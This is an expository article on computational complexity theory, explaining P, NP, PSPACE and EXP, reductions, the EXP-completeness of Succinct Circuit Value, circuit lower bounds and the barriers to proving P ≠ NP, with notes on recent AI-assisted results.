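# Computational complexity as a limit on intelligent systems: P, NP, PSPACE and the Succinct Circuit Value problem

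## What do P, NP, PSPACE and EXP measure?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger. It grew out of computability theory, the study of what a machine can compute given unlimited time, and took its present shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Its central question, still open in December 2026, is whether P equals NP, or roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2016) gives a jigsaw puzzle, an encrypted message, an airline's timetable and the weights of a neural network as examples of what the answer could affect. A lower bound on a problem applies to every possible algorithm for it, and so to a very capable machine as much as a simple one. This is why the theory comes up in arguments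 about how far artificial intelligence could go.

A "problem" in this theory is an infinite family of questions, and each question is an "instance". For example, deciding whether any given number is prime is a problem, and deciding whether 91 is prime is an instance of it. The distinction matters for games because checkers on the ordinary board has finitely many positions, so one table could in principle hold all the answers. Theorists therefore study checkers on an n × n board, as Fortnow (2005) explains in *Beyond NP*.

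### How running time grows

The size of an instance is n, the number of bits needed to write it down. This matters for numbers because a short numeral can denote an enormous number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example that 60 binary digits can express a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trial division, the schoolbook way to look for a factor of x, divides x by 2, 3, 4 and so on. If x has n bits, this can take about 2^n divisions, or about 2^(n/2) if it stops at the square root of x, which is enough to find a factor. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs far fewer divisions, at most about five per decimal digit.

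Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes n³ steps on an input of length n finishes an input of length 100 in a millisecond. Trial division up to the square root of a 100-bit number takes about 2^50 steps, or 13 days. Without the square-root shortcut, it takes 2^100 steps, or about 4 × 10^13 years. At 200 bits, trial division takes 2^100 steps even with the shortcut, while the n³ algorithm takes eight milliseconds. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, as n, n² and n³ do, and exponential if the length is in the exponent, as in 2^n.

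Inputs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The usual convention is to measure the worst case, so an algorithm's running time at length n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that length. Average-case analysis considers inputs drawn from some distribution and can give a very different answer. Gasarch (2015), in *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*, warns that a problem may be easier in practice than its classification suggests if the hard inputs do not come up.

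Theorists also ignore constant factors, which depend on the hardware and on details of the encoding. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, from some input length onwards, its running time stays below c · n² for some constant c. Even the exponent depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine, the simple tape-reading device used in the formal definitions, can simulate T steps of a modern random-access computer in at most about T⁴ steps, according to the textbook chapter *Modeling running time*. Switching between these machines doesn't change whether an algorithm's running time is polynomial, because the fourth power of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Running time also stays polynomial when one polynomial-time algorithm calls another.

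In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed polynomial time as the formal criterion for "feasible" computation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* reports that Cobham considered relative difficulty a property of the function itself, as uncomputability is. The criterion is still used, but taken literally it has absurd consequences. It counts an algorithm that takes n^100 steps as feasible, although that means 2^100 steps on an input of length two. It also excludes an algorithm that takes 1.0000001^n steps, although for an input of length 100 million the formula gives only about 22,000 steps, fewer than it takes to read the input.

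Aaronson gives an empirical answer: most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, and where the first polynomial algorithm took n^6 or n^10 steps, later work often lowered the exponent. This seems right as a generalisation, but Gasarch describes two exceptions. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The simplex method of 1947 solves it quickly in most cases but is not polynomial in the worst case. The first polynomial algorithm, the ellipsoid method of 1979, is slow in practice. In 1984 Karmarkar found the first method that is both polynomial and fast in practice.

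In the other exception, a large constant makes a polynomial algorithm impractical. The problem is to decide whether a network of n points contains 17 points that together touch every link. Trying every set of 17 takes about n^17 steps. A deep theorem about graphs yields an n³ algorithm, but its constant is so large that nobody could run it. An elementary method starts with any link. One of its two ends must be among the 17, so the method tries both, deleting the chosen point each time and repeating to a depth of 17. This takes time proportional to n, with a constant of roughly 2^17, or about 13 milliseconds for a hundred points on the machine above. All three algorithms are polynomial, so membership in P is good evidence that a problem is practical, but not a guarantee.

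### Four classes

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The standard example is finding the shortest route on a map, stated as "is there a route from here to there of length at most k?" A problem can be in P even if it has a huge number of candidate solutions. Here, the number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of junctions, but Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't list them. It works out the distance to each junction, nearest first, from the distances it has already found, which takes on the order of v² arithmetic operations for v junctions.

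**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, the instance is a formula such as

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each clause has at most three literals, a literal being a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2^n choices, but anyone who has a good one can prove it by writing it down. The definition demands nothing similar for "no" answers. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition in terms of a machine that may branch at every step and accepts if any branch does. They do not mean "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP.

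These classes are defined by yes-or-no questions, though what people want is the solution. For 3-SAT, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question also gives a fast way to find a solution. One can ask whether the formula has a solution with x true, fix x accordingly, and do the same for each remaining variable, which gives a full solution after about n questions for n variables. The same method works for optimisation. One can ask whether there is a solution with value at least K, then narrow the range of K until the largest such value is found.

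**PSPACE** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its representative problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, where each variable is introduced by "there is" or "for all". Such a formula describes a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables to make the formula true, and the other sets the "for all" variables to make it false. They move in the order in which the variables appear, and the formula is true exactly when the "there is" player can always win. For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is true exactly when x and y differ. If "for all x there is a y" precedes it, the quantified formula is true, because the "there is" player moves second and can choose the opposite value. If "there is a y such that for all x" precedes it, the quantified formula is false, because the "for all"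 player moves second and can choose the same value.

A satisfying assignment for 3-SAT is short, with one value for each variable. A winning strategy in the game must contain a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, and the number of those sequences grows exponentially, so nobody knows how to give a short proof of "yes" in general. A program can still find the winner using only polynomial memory, because it can play out the lines one at a time and store only the current line and what it has learned at each move. According to Fortnow, PSPACE also includes the more general problem of deciding who wins when two players take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of moves and a polynomial-time judge then names the winner.

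**EXP** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time 2^p(n), where p is a polynomial. A typical member is the problem of deciding whether a given program answers "yes" on a given input within k steps, where k is written in binary. A 100-bit limit can stand for about 10^30 steps, and the obvious method is to run the program for that long. If k were instead written as a row of k ones, the same simulation would take polynomial time, but only because the input would be exponentially longer. Membership in EXP sets only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Students sometimes read it as "not in P", and *Modeling running time* explicitly cautions against this mistake. The shortest-route problem, for example, is in both P and EXP.

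An uncomputable problem has no algorithm, while an intractable one has an algorithm that takes too long to be useful. Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is uncomputable. Only the step limit k ensures that a machine could in principle always finish the simulation problem above.

### Reductions and completeness

Much of the theory consists of comparing problems through reductions. A reduction is a fast way to translate any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer.

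A clique in a network is a set of points that are all linked to one another. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a task for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. The three-clause formula above can be turned into a clique problem. We draw one point for each literal in each clause, nine in all, and link two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, so x in the first clause has no link to ¬x in the second. Six of the 27 pairs from different clauses are contradictory, which leaves 21 links. The problem is then to decide whether this network has a clique of three.

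If the network contains a clique of three points, they must come from three different clauses, since points from the same clause are not linked. No two of them contradict each other, so all three literals can be true at once, which satisfies every clause. For example, the clique made up of y from the first clause, ¬x from the second and y from the third gives the assignment "y true, x false, z either way", which satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause, and picking one true literal from each gives a clique. The same method turns a formula of m clauses into a network of at most 3m points and the question of whether it contains a clique of size m. Building the network for a thousand clauses means checking about 4.5 million pairs of points, which is trivial.

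So a fast algorithm for clique would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, because we could translate the 3-SAT problem into a clique problem and solve that. The translation therefore shows that clique is at least as hard as 3-SAT, up to a polynomial, not the other way around.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and reductions can be chained, so the translation above makes clique NP-complete too. Richard Karp showed this for clique and a number of other well-known problems in 1972. According to *P Versus NP*, his short account of that work, thousands more problems have since been shown to be NP-complete. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial algorithms, in which case P equals NP, or none of them does.

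Problems are often hard for a class without being complete for it. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is NP-hard, since 3-SAT is the special case in which every variable is preceded by "there is", but nobody has shown that the problem is in NP. It is complete for PSPACE, and the simulation problem is complete for EXP. Among games, a generalised version of Hex is PSPACE-complete, while checkers on an n × n board is EXP-complete. One relevant difference is that the rules of checkers do not limit the number of turns to a polynomial in the size of the board.

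### Circuits

In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that *every* problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. Their argument is easiest to follow using Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes an output from input bits. Its size is the number of gates.

Any problem in NP has an algorithm that checks proofs. For inputs of a given length, one can unroll that algorithm into a circuit of polynomial size that outputs 1 exactly when the proof is valid. Each gate then gets a new variable, and clauses force that variable to equal the gate's output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses (a ∨ ¬c), (b ∨ ¬c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) enforce this. A last clause requires the circuit's final output to be 1. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when a valid proof exists, and it is an instance of 3-SAT because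 each gate has at most two inputs and one output, so each clause involves at most three variables.

Circuits also introduce a distinction between uniform and non-uniform computation, which matters for lower bounds. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. In uniform computation, a single algorithm handles all lengths, like an ordinary program. Non-uniform computation allows a separate circuit for each length. The circuits for lengths 999 and 1,000 may have nothing in common, and nobody has to know how to find either one. P/poly is the class of problems that have non-uniform circuit families of polynomial size.

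P/poly contains all of P and some uncomputable problems. In one such problem, all programs are numbered, and the correct answer for every input of length n is "yes" if program n eventually halts and "no" otherwise. All inputs of the same length have the same answer, so a trivial circuit can output it. The right sequence of circuits exists, although no algorithm can produce it. A proof that small circuits cannot solve a problem is therefore a stronger result than a proof that no fast algorithm can.

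### How the classes nest

The four classes form a chain, P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP, where ⊆ means that every problem in the left class is also in the right class.

- P ⊆ NP, because a checker that can solve the problem by itself can ignore the proof and do so.
- NP ⊆ PSPACE, because a program can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory for each.
- PSPACE ⊆ EXP, because a machine with p(n) bits of memory has at most 2^p(n) different states, so that after that many steps it has either halted or begun to repeat itself for ever.

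None of these arguments shows that the larger class contains a problem the smaller one doesn't. But in 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that machines can always solve more problems when given sufficiently more time, which implies that P ≠ EXP. If all three inclusions in P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP were equalities, P would equal EXP, so at least one must be strict, though nobody has proved which.

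## What is the Succinct Circuit Value problem, and why does no fast algorithm for it exist?

The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of a Boolean circuit that may be too large to write out, given a much smaller circuit that describes it. The problem is in EXP but not in P. The proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it is short and relies on no unproved assumption.

### Ordinary and succinct circuits

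An instance of the ordinary Circuit Value problem is a circuit, written out gate by gate, together with values for its inputs. The question is whether the circuit outputs 1. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, then evaluate them in that order. Suppose a circuit has inputs x and y, and gate 1 is x OR y, gate 2 is x AND y, gate 3 is NOT gate 2, and gate 4 is gate 1 AND gate 3. If x = 1 and y = 0, the gates have the values 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the output is 1. Evaluating each gate uses at most two earlier values, so the running time is proportional to the number of gates. At a billion steps a second, a million gates take a few milliseconds.

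The lecture notes *CMPT 407* (Kabanets, 2017) prove that Circuit Value is complete for P, which means that every problem in P can be translated into a question about the value of a circuit. These translations, called reductions, may use only a logarithmic amount of working memory. Polynomial-time reductions would be useless for defining completeness here, because a reduction could solve the original problem itself and output a trivial circuit with the right answer.

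Now suppose the circuit has 2^100 gates, or about 10^30. If its wiring follows a pattern, a small circuit D may be able to describe it. D takes the number i of a gate, written with n bits, and outputs the gate's type (AND, OR, NOT, or a constant 0 or 1) and the numbers of the gates that feed it, which must be smaller than i. D can therefore describe a circuit of up to 2^n gates. An instance of Succinct Circuit Value consists of D alone, and the problem is to decide whether the last gate of the large circuit outputs 1. In Kabanets's version, D returns the description one bit at a time and the large circuit's input comes separately, but these differences change the difficulty by at most a polynomial.

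Galperin and Wigderson began the study of such descriptions in the early 1980s, according to *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016). They studied networks described by a small circuit that outputs 1 if two given points have a link between them. Telling whether a network has any links at all is trivial with an ordinary list of links, but NP-hard with the succinct description, because it means determining whether any input makes the small circuit output 1. In 1986 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that clique and many other NP-complete problems become complete for NEXP when their instances are succinct. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Papadimitriou's textbook *Computational Complexity* (1994) covers the corresponding step from P to EXP, which applies to Circuit Value.

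### A chain of 2^100 gates

Very few large circuits have a short description, because there are far more large circuits than short descriptions. Some of those that do are regular enough to evaluate easily. For example, let gate 0 be the constant 0 and let every later gate negate the one before it. D then only has to check whether its input is zero and otherwise subtract one, which takes a few hundred gates for a 100-bit number. The gate values alternate between 0 and 1, so gate i outputs 1 exactly when i is odd. The last gate is number 2^100 − 1, which is odd, so the answer is 1. Evaluating the gates one at a time would take about 2^100 steps.

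A small change to D removes this shortcut. Let D contain a test T, and let gate i negate its predecessor's output if i passes T and copy it otherwise. The last gate now outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of gates have numbers that pass. If T treats the bits of i as true-or-false values and checks whether they satisfy a 3-SAT formula, the answer depends on whether the formula has an odd or even number of solutions (leaving out the all-false assignment, which is gate 0). Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for determining whether that number is odd or even.

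Some instances are even harder than the modified chain. A program can evaluate the chain with very little memory because it only has to store the current gate number and one bit. In the harder instances, each stage of the calculation produces exponentially many values that later stages may need.

### Every exponential-time computation fits in such a circuit

The proof first shows that Succinct Circuit Value is in EXP. A program can run D on all 2^n gate numbers, write down the whole circuit and evaluate it in order. This takes 2^n times a polynomial number of steps.

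The second step is to show that every problem in EXP reduces to Succinct Circuit Value. Each such problem has a Turing machine that solves it in at most T steps, where T is exponential in a polynomial of the input length. We can record the machine's computation in a table with a row for each moment and a column for each tape cell the machine could reach. Since the machine moves at most one cell per step, about 2T columns are enough. Each entry records the symbol in that cell at that moment, whether the machine's reading head is there, and if so, the machine's internal state.

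In one step, the machine can change only the cell under its head, and the head can move only to a neighbouring cell. The entry in column j therefore depends only on the entries in columns j − 1, j and j + 1 of the row above. The rule is the same throughout the table, so one small circuit, which Kabanets calls Step, can compute any entry from these three. If we put a copy of Step at every position below the top row and wire the copies together, we get a circuit that performs the whole computation.

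This grid of copies is exponentially large, but a small D can describe it. A gate's number consists of its row, its column and its position inside its copy of Step. For a wire that stays inside the copy, D looks up the fixed wiring of Step. For a wire that comes from outside, D subtracts one from the row number and either keeps the column number or changes it by one. For the top row, D returns the symbols of the original input, followed by blanks. We can also have the machine return to its starting cell before it answers and then stay there, so that the last gate needs to read only one entry.

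For example, a computation of 2^100 steps needs about 2^100 rows and 2^101 columns, so the position of an entry takes about 201 bits, plus a few more for the gate within Step. In general, the size of D is polynomial in the length of the original input, and a program can write D in polynomial time. The large circuit outputs 1 exactly when the machine outputs "yes", so this construction is a reduction, and Succinct Circuit Value is EXP-complete.

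The shape of the table also helps explain the difference between PSPACE and EXP. If a table has exponentially many rows but only polynomially many columns, a program can compute it row by row and keep only the latest row, which takes polynomial memory. In the general case, each row is also exponentially long, so this method needs exponential memory. A few rules can likewise describe an enormous number of positions in a planning problem or game, or an enormous tree of questions in some proposals for supervising AI systems.

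### The diagonal argument

The last step is to prove that P ≠ EXP. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 by diagonalization, the method Turing had used for the halting problem. Diagonalization relies on the fact that programs are strings of bits, so a program can take its own code as input.

Let F be a program that takes a string M of n bits, treats M as a program, and simulates it for 2^n steps with M itself as the input. If M outputs "yes" within that time, F outputs "no". Otherwise, F outputs "yes".

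1. The simulation takes 2^n steps times a modest overhead, so the problem that F solves is in EXP.
2. Suppose that some program A solves the same problem in at most n^k steps, for some constant k.
3. Unused instructions make A's code longer without changing its answers or its running time. We can therefore choose a version of A whose code has a length n with n^k < 2^n. For k = 3, any length from 10 bits up satisfies this inequality, and for k = 100 a length of 1,000 bits is enough.
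4. Run this version of A on its own code. It finishes in fewer than 2^n steps, so F's simulation reaches its answer, and F gives the opposite answer.

But we assumed that A agrees with F on every input, so no such A exists. The name "diagonal" comes from a grid in which the programs label the rows and their codes, in the same order, label the columns. F differs from each fast program somewhere on the diagonal.

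If Succinct Circuit Value had a polynomial-time algorithm, the reduction would give one for F's problem too, which is impossible. This combination of a hierarchy theorem with an efficient reduction dates from 1972. Stockmeyer and Meyer recall in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that they used it then to prove exponential lower bounds for problems people already had reasons to study, rather than ones contrived to be hard.

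The proof doesn't depend on whether P = NP. If P = NP, then 3-SAT and clique have polynomial-time algorithms, but Succinct Circuit Value still has none. The proof is also constructive. Given a supposed fast algorithm for Succinct Circuit Value and a polynomial bound on its running time, we can find a description D on which the algorithm gives the wrong answer. To do this, we combine the algorithm with the reduction to make a fast program for F's problem, lengthen that program's code as in step 3, and work out D from the lengthened program.

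A more careful reduction can show that brute force is nearly optimal. Ryan Williams does this for Succinct 3-SAT in a 2011 guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 71*. In this problem, a circuit with n inputs describes a formula about 2^n bits long, and the task is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Williams proves that even a machine that can guess a solution without searching for it needs 2^n steps, up to a polynomial factor, so it can do little better than write out the formula and check its guess.

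### Worst cases, growth and randomness

The theorem is about worst cases. Any correct algorithm for Succinct Circuit Value must exceed every polynomial time limit on infinitely many instances, but it can be fast on others, such as the chain of NOT gates. The proof does not show how common the hard instances are, and the ones it constructs come from programs that take their own code as input, unlike most practical problems.

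The theorem also describes how running time grows with input length. Stockmeyer and Meyer point out that a lower bound of c^n, with c slightly above 1, may not become impractically large until inputs are very long. To learn anything about inputs of a given size, one has to work through the proof and keep track of the constants.

The diagonal argument does not rule out a fast randomised algorithm for Succinct Circuit Value, meaning one that flips coins and may give a wrong answer with some small probability. The argument works because 2^n eventually exceeds n^k for every k, so one program F can deal with all polynomial-time programs. But the obvious way to find the more likely answer of an algorithm that flips n^k coins is to try all 2^(n^k) outcomes, and no single program in EXP has enough time to do that for every k.

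Few theorists would expect a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for Succinct Circuit Value to exist. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs exponentially large circuits at all large enough input lengths, then randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve only problems in P. The time hierarchy theorem implies that Succinct Circuit Value is not in P, so these algorithms could not solve it either. But nobody has proved that any problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits that large.

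### A separate circuit for each length

The time hierarchy theorem is about Turing machines, and it rules out only a single algorithm that works for all input lengths. When inputs have a maximum length, as in checkers on an ordinary board, the theorem does not show how large a device must be to give the same answers as a full table. Williams gives the example of a program with a billion lines of code that quickly solves every 3-SAT formula with fewer than a billion clauses.

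A trained neural network with fixed weights, a maximum input length and a maximum number of steps is a finite device, so we can unroll its computation into a fixed circuit. Developers can also train a new, larger network for longer inputs, which gives a series of circuits, one for each input length. A series of polynomial-size circuits can solve Succinct Circuit Value if and only if EXP is contained in P/poly, and whether that containment holds was still an open question in November 2026.

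Shannon showed in 1949, by a counting argument, that most functions need huge circuits. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits. Kabanets estimates that there are at most about ((n + 3)s²)^s circuits with s gates. For n = 20 and s = 10,000, this bound is roughly 2^311,000, but there are 2^1,048,576 functions, so almost no function of 20 bits has a circuit that small. In general, most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates. The difficulty is proving that a particular function, such as the answer to Succinct Circuit Value, needs that many.

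The known lower bounds for particular functions are very weak. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the best lower bound for any function in P as about 3.5n gates. It also considers E^NP, a much larger class in which a program can run for 2^O(n) steps and query a solver for NP problems. Until October 2026, nobody could prove that any problem in this class needs more than a constant times n gates. The first such bound, of about n√(log n) gates, is a by-product of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables takes time exponential in n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the faster 3-SAT algorithm behind the refutation.

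Chukhin and colleagues list it as an open problem whether any problem in E^NP needs even n log n gates. This shows how far the field is from knowing whether EXP has polynomial-size circuits. A proof that it doesn't would settle the n log n question, because some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) would then also lack polynomial-size circuits, and E^NP contains every problem solvable in that time.

Researchers have proved strong bounds only for larger classes. Around 1973 Meyer showed that a program with exponential memory can compute a function of the maximum possible circuit complexity, by searching through all functions and all circuits until it finds the first function that is hard enough. Later work proved strong bounds for classes smaller than exponential memory. One is symmetric exponential time, in which the correct answer, "yes" or "no", always has an exponentially long supporting argument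 that holds up against any argument for the other answer. Chukhin and colleagues cite a near-maximum bound for this class. *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) adds that problems with polynomial-size circuits form a negligible part of it, in a sense borrowed from topology. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) concerns another class, of exponential-time machines helped by an untrusted prover whose claims a randomised checker tests.

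The diagonal argument does not extend straightforwardly to EXP and circuits. It would still work if every program could call an oracle, a subroutine that answers certain questions in one step. But Williams notes that with some oracles, polynomial-size circuits can solve everything in NEXP, and so everything in EXP. A proof that they cannot solve everything in EXP without an oracle must therefore use some fact about computation that fails when those oracles are present.

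Two results from November 2026 come close to the question but don't answer it. Chukhin and colleagues prove that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that some problem with proofs of length 2^O(n), checkable in similar time, needs Boolean circuits of at least 2^n/(2n) gates. The second is a version of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply instead of combining bits. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP. Chukhin and colleagues had already noted that their version follows from a proof over any one number field, so it is now a theorem, and we can no longer infer anything about Boolean circuits from their result.

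The VP ≠ VNP proofs are also interesting here because algebraic circuits are non-uniform too. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, observes that both proofs end in a diagonalization, so diagonalization can help prove lower bounds against at least one kind of non-uniform circuit. However, algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the theorem does not imply the corresponding Boolean statement, and argues that it gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

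We don't know in general whether EXP has polynomial-size circuits, but we know that it does not if P = NP. Karp and Lipton published Meyer's proof of this in 1980. Suppose that P = NP and that EXP does have such circuits. Finding the entry at a given row and column of a computation table is a problem in EXP, so some small circuit C would give every entry of the table for a particular input. C would then be a short proof of the final answer, if we could check that each of its entries follows from the three above. A single wrong entry is a short proof that C is faulty, so this check takes polynomial time because P = NP. Finding a valid C is then an NP problem, so it takes polynomial time too. That would put all of EXP in P, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

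So either P ≠ NP, or EXP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Most theorists believe both.

### A bound for sentences of 610 symbols

At least one problem has a proven lower bound that applies to every possible circuit at a specific input length. Stockmeyer and Meyer obtained this bound in 1974 and published it in a journal in 2002. The problem is to decide whether sentences in a logic called WS1S are true. These sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, and can use "for all", "there is", comparisons and set membership. For example, "for every finite set S there is a number that is not in S" is a true sentence.

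Their alphabet has 63 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits and a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. Shorter sentences are padded with blanks. They prove that any circuit that correctly decides all of these sentences has more than 10^125 gates. By their estimate, the known universe could hold at most 10^125 protons, even packed tightly. The bound limits running time as well as hardware, because a Turing machine that runs for t steps can be converted into a circuit of about t log t gates.

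With the parameters that lead to 610 symbols, the same counting argument shows that some function of 429 bits needs more than 2^419 gates. Let f be the first such function in a fixed ordering of all functions. Sets of numbers can encode both functions and circuits, so for any particular x, a WS1S sentence of at most 610 symbols can state that f(x) = 1. About 130 of those symbols are the digits of x. A circuit that decides every sentence of this length can therefore compute f, with a few extra gates to insert x into the sentence, so it must be almost as large as the smallest circuit for f. After allowances, the bound is 2^416 gates, slightly more than 10^125.

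Stockmeyer and Meyer compare this to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen. Here, a short sentence defines a function that no small circuit can compute, which is not a contradiction. It follows that no small circuit can decide all such sentences.

Randomness hardly helps. A circuit that uses random bits and is correct with probability at least 2/3 on every sentence still needs at least 10^125 gates when sentences can be up to 614 symbols long, compared with 610 for a circuit without random bits.

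The bound does not carry over to Succinct Circuit Value, because WS1S is a far harder problem. Meyer showed in 1972 that no algorithm decides WS1S in time bounded by any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), so the problem lies well outside EXP. The bound also applies only to the worst case. Any circuit or trained network that fits in the universe must give the wrong answer for at least one sentence of 610 symbols or fewer, but it could still be right about nearly all the sentences anyone would want to check.

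## How sure is it that P, NP and PSPACE differ?

Nobody has proved that any two of the classes P, NP and PSPACE are different. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* described P versus NP as an open question on 3 December 2026. P versus PSPACE is also open, even though a PSPACE program may run for exponential time. P ≠ PSPACE is the safest of these conjectures, because either P ≠ NP or NP ≠ PSPACE would imply it. If P = PSPACE, all three classes are the same, and a polynomial-time program can play every game of polynomial length perfectly.

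Most theorists expect P ≠ NP. In William Gasarch's polls of theorists, the share who held this view rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

### Reasons for belief and for caution

The simplest evidence that P and NP differ is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. *Computational Complexity* puts the number of known NP-complete problems at tens of thousands. They come from scheduling, biology, chip design and many other fields, and researchers often worked on them without knowing the problems were connected. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would have given one for all of them.

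Theorists have also classified thousands of problems, many of them close to the boundary between easy and hard, and have never found one that is both in P and NP-complete, which would be a strange coincidence if P = NP. Small changes can move a problem across this boundary. To colour a network with two colours so that linked points differ, we can colour one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on until we finish or hit a contradiction. With three colours, each step leaves a choice, and the problem is NP-complete. Likewise, satisfiability is in P if every clause has at most two literals and NP-complete if clauses may have three.

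Another argument that P and NP differ concerns mathematical proofs. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, so deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is an NP problem (if the limit counts towards the input length). If P = NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls an old joke that a proof of P = NP would earn seven Millennium Prizes, worth a million dollars each, because one could use it to solve the other six problems. It seems implausible that finding proofs is never much harder than checking them.

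AI systems have since found proofs of many famous conjectures without a fast algorithm for NP. This makes the argument less intuitive but doesn't refute it, because P = NP would require a method that succeeds on every statement with a short proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that these were under 10% of the problems its system had tried.

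The main reason for caution is that an algorithm for clique need not search for a clique. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) gives a made-up example from Gasarch. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of the network, a list of numbers derived from its table of links, and answers "yes" if there are primes p and q for which the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every method of this sort, including those nobody has thought of.

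Failed searches also proved weaker evidence than many theorists had assumed. In 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found a Fourier transform algorithm that takes fewer than n log n steps. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, dates the n log n barrier to the 1960s. Both results show that a search can succeed suddenly after decades of failure, though neither shows that NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

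It is also possible that P = NP but the polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems are too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha expects that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice (quoted in Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

### Three obstacles to a proof

Complexity theorists have proved that several of their techniques cannot settle P versus NP. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives relativization as an example of such a barrier. Relativization concerns oracles, which answer certain questions in one step.

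The diagonal argument for P ≠ EXP still works if every program can call the same oracle, because the simulator can pass the calls on. A similar argument cannot prove P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP would then hold with every oracle, and in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which they differ.

P and NP both equal PSPACE when programs can use an oracle that solves a PSPACE-complete problem, such as deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A polynomial-time program with this oracle can solve every problem in PSPACE. Giving it short proofs to check adds no power, because a program with polynomial memory could try all the proofs and work out the oracle's answers itself.

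To make P and NP differ, we can use an oracle that holds a secret list of bit strings and reveals whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. A string on the list is a short proof of "yes" that one call can check, so the problem is in NP. But a program that makes n³ calls can test only a million of the roughly 10^30 strings of length 100. We can therefore build the list so that the program gives the wrong answer. We run the program and answer "no" to every call. If it concludes that the list has no string of this length, we add one that it didn't test, and if it concludes that there is one, we add none. Repeating this for every polynomial-time program, each at a different length, puts the problem outside P.

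The same two oracles block P versus PSPACE. So either separation needs a proof that fails with at least one oracle.

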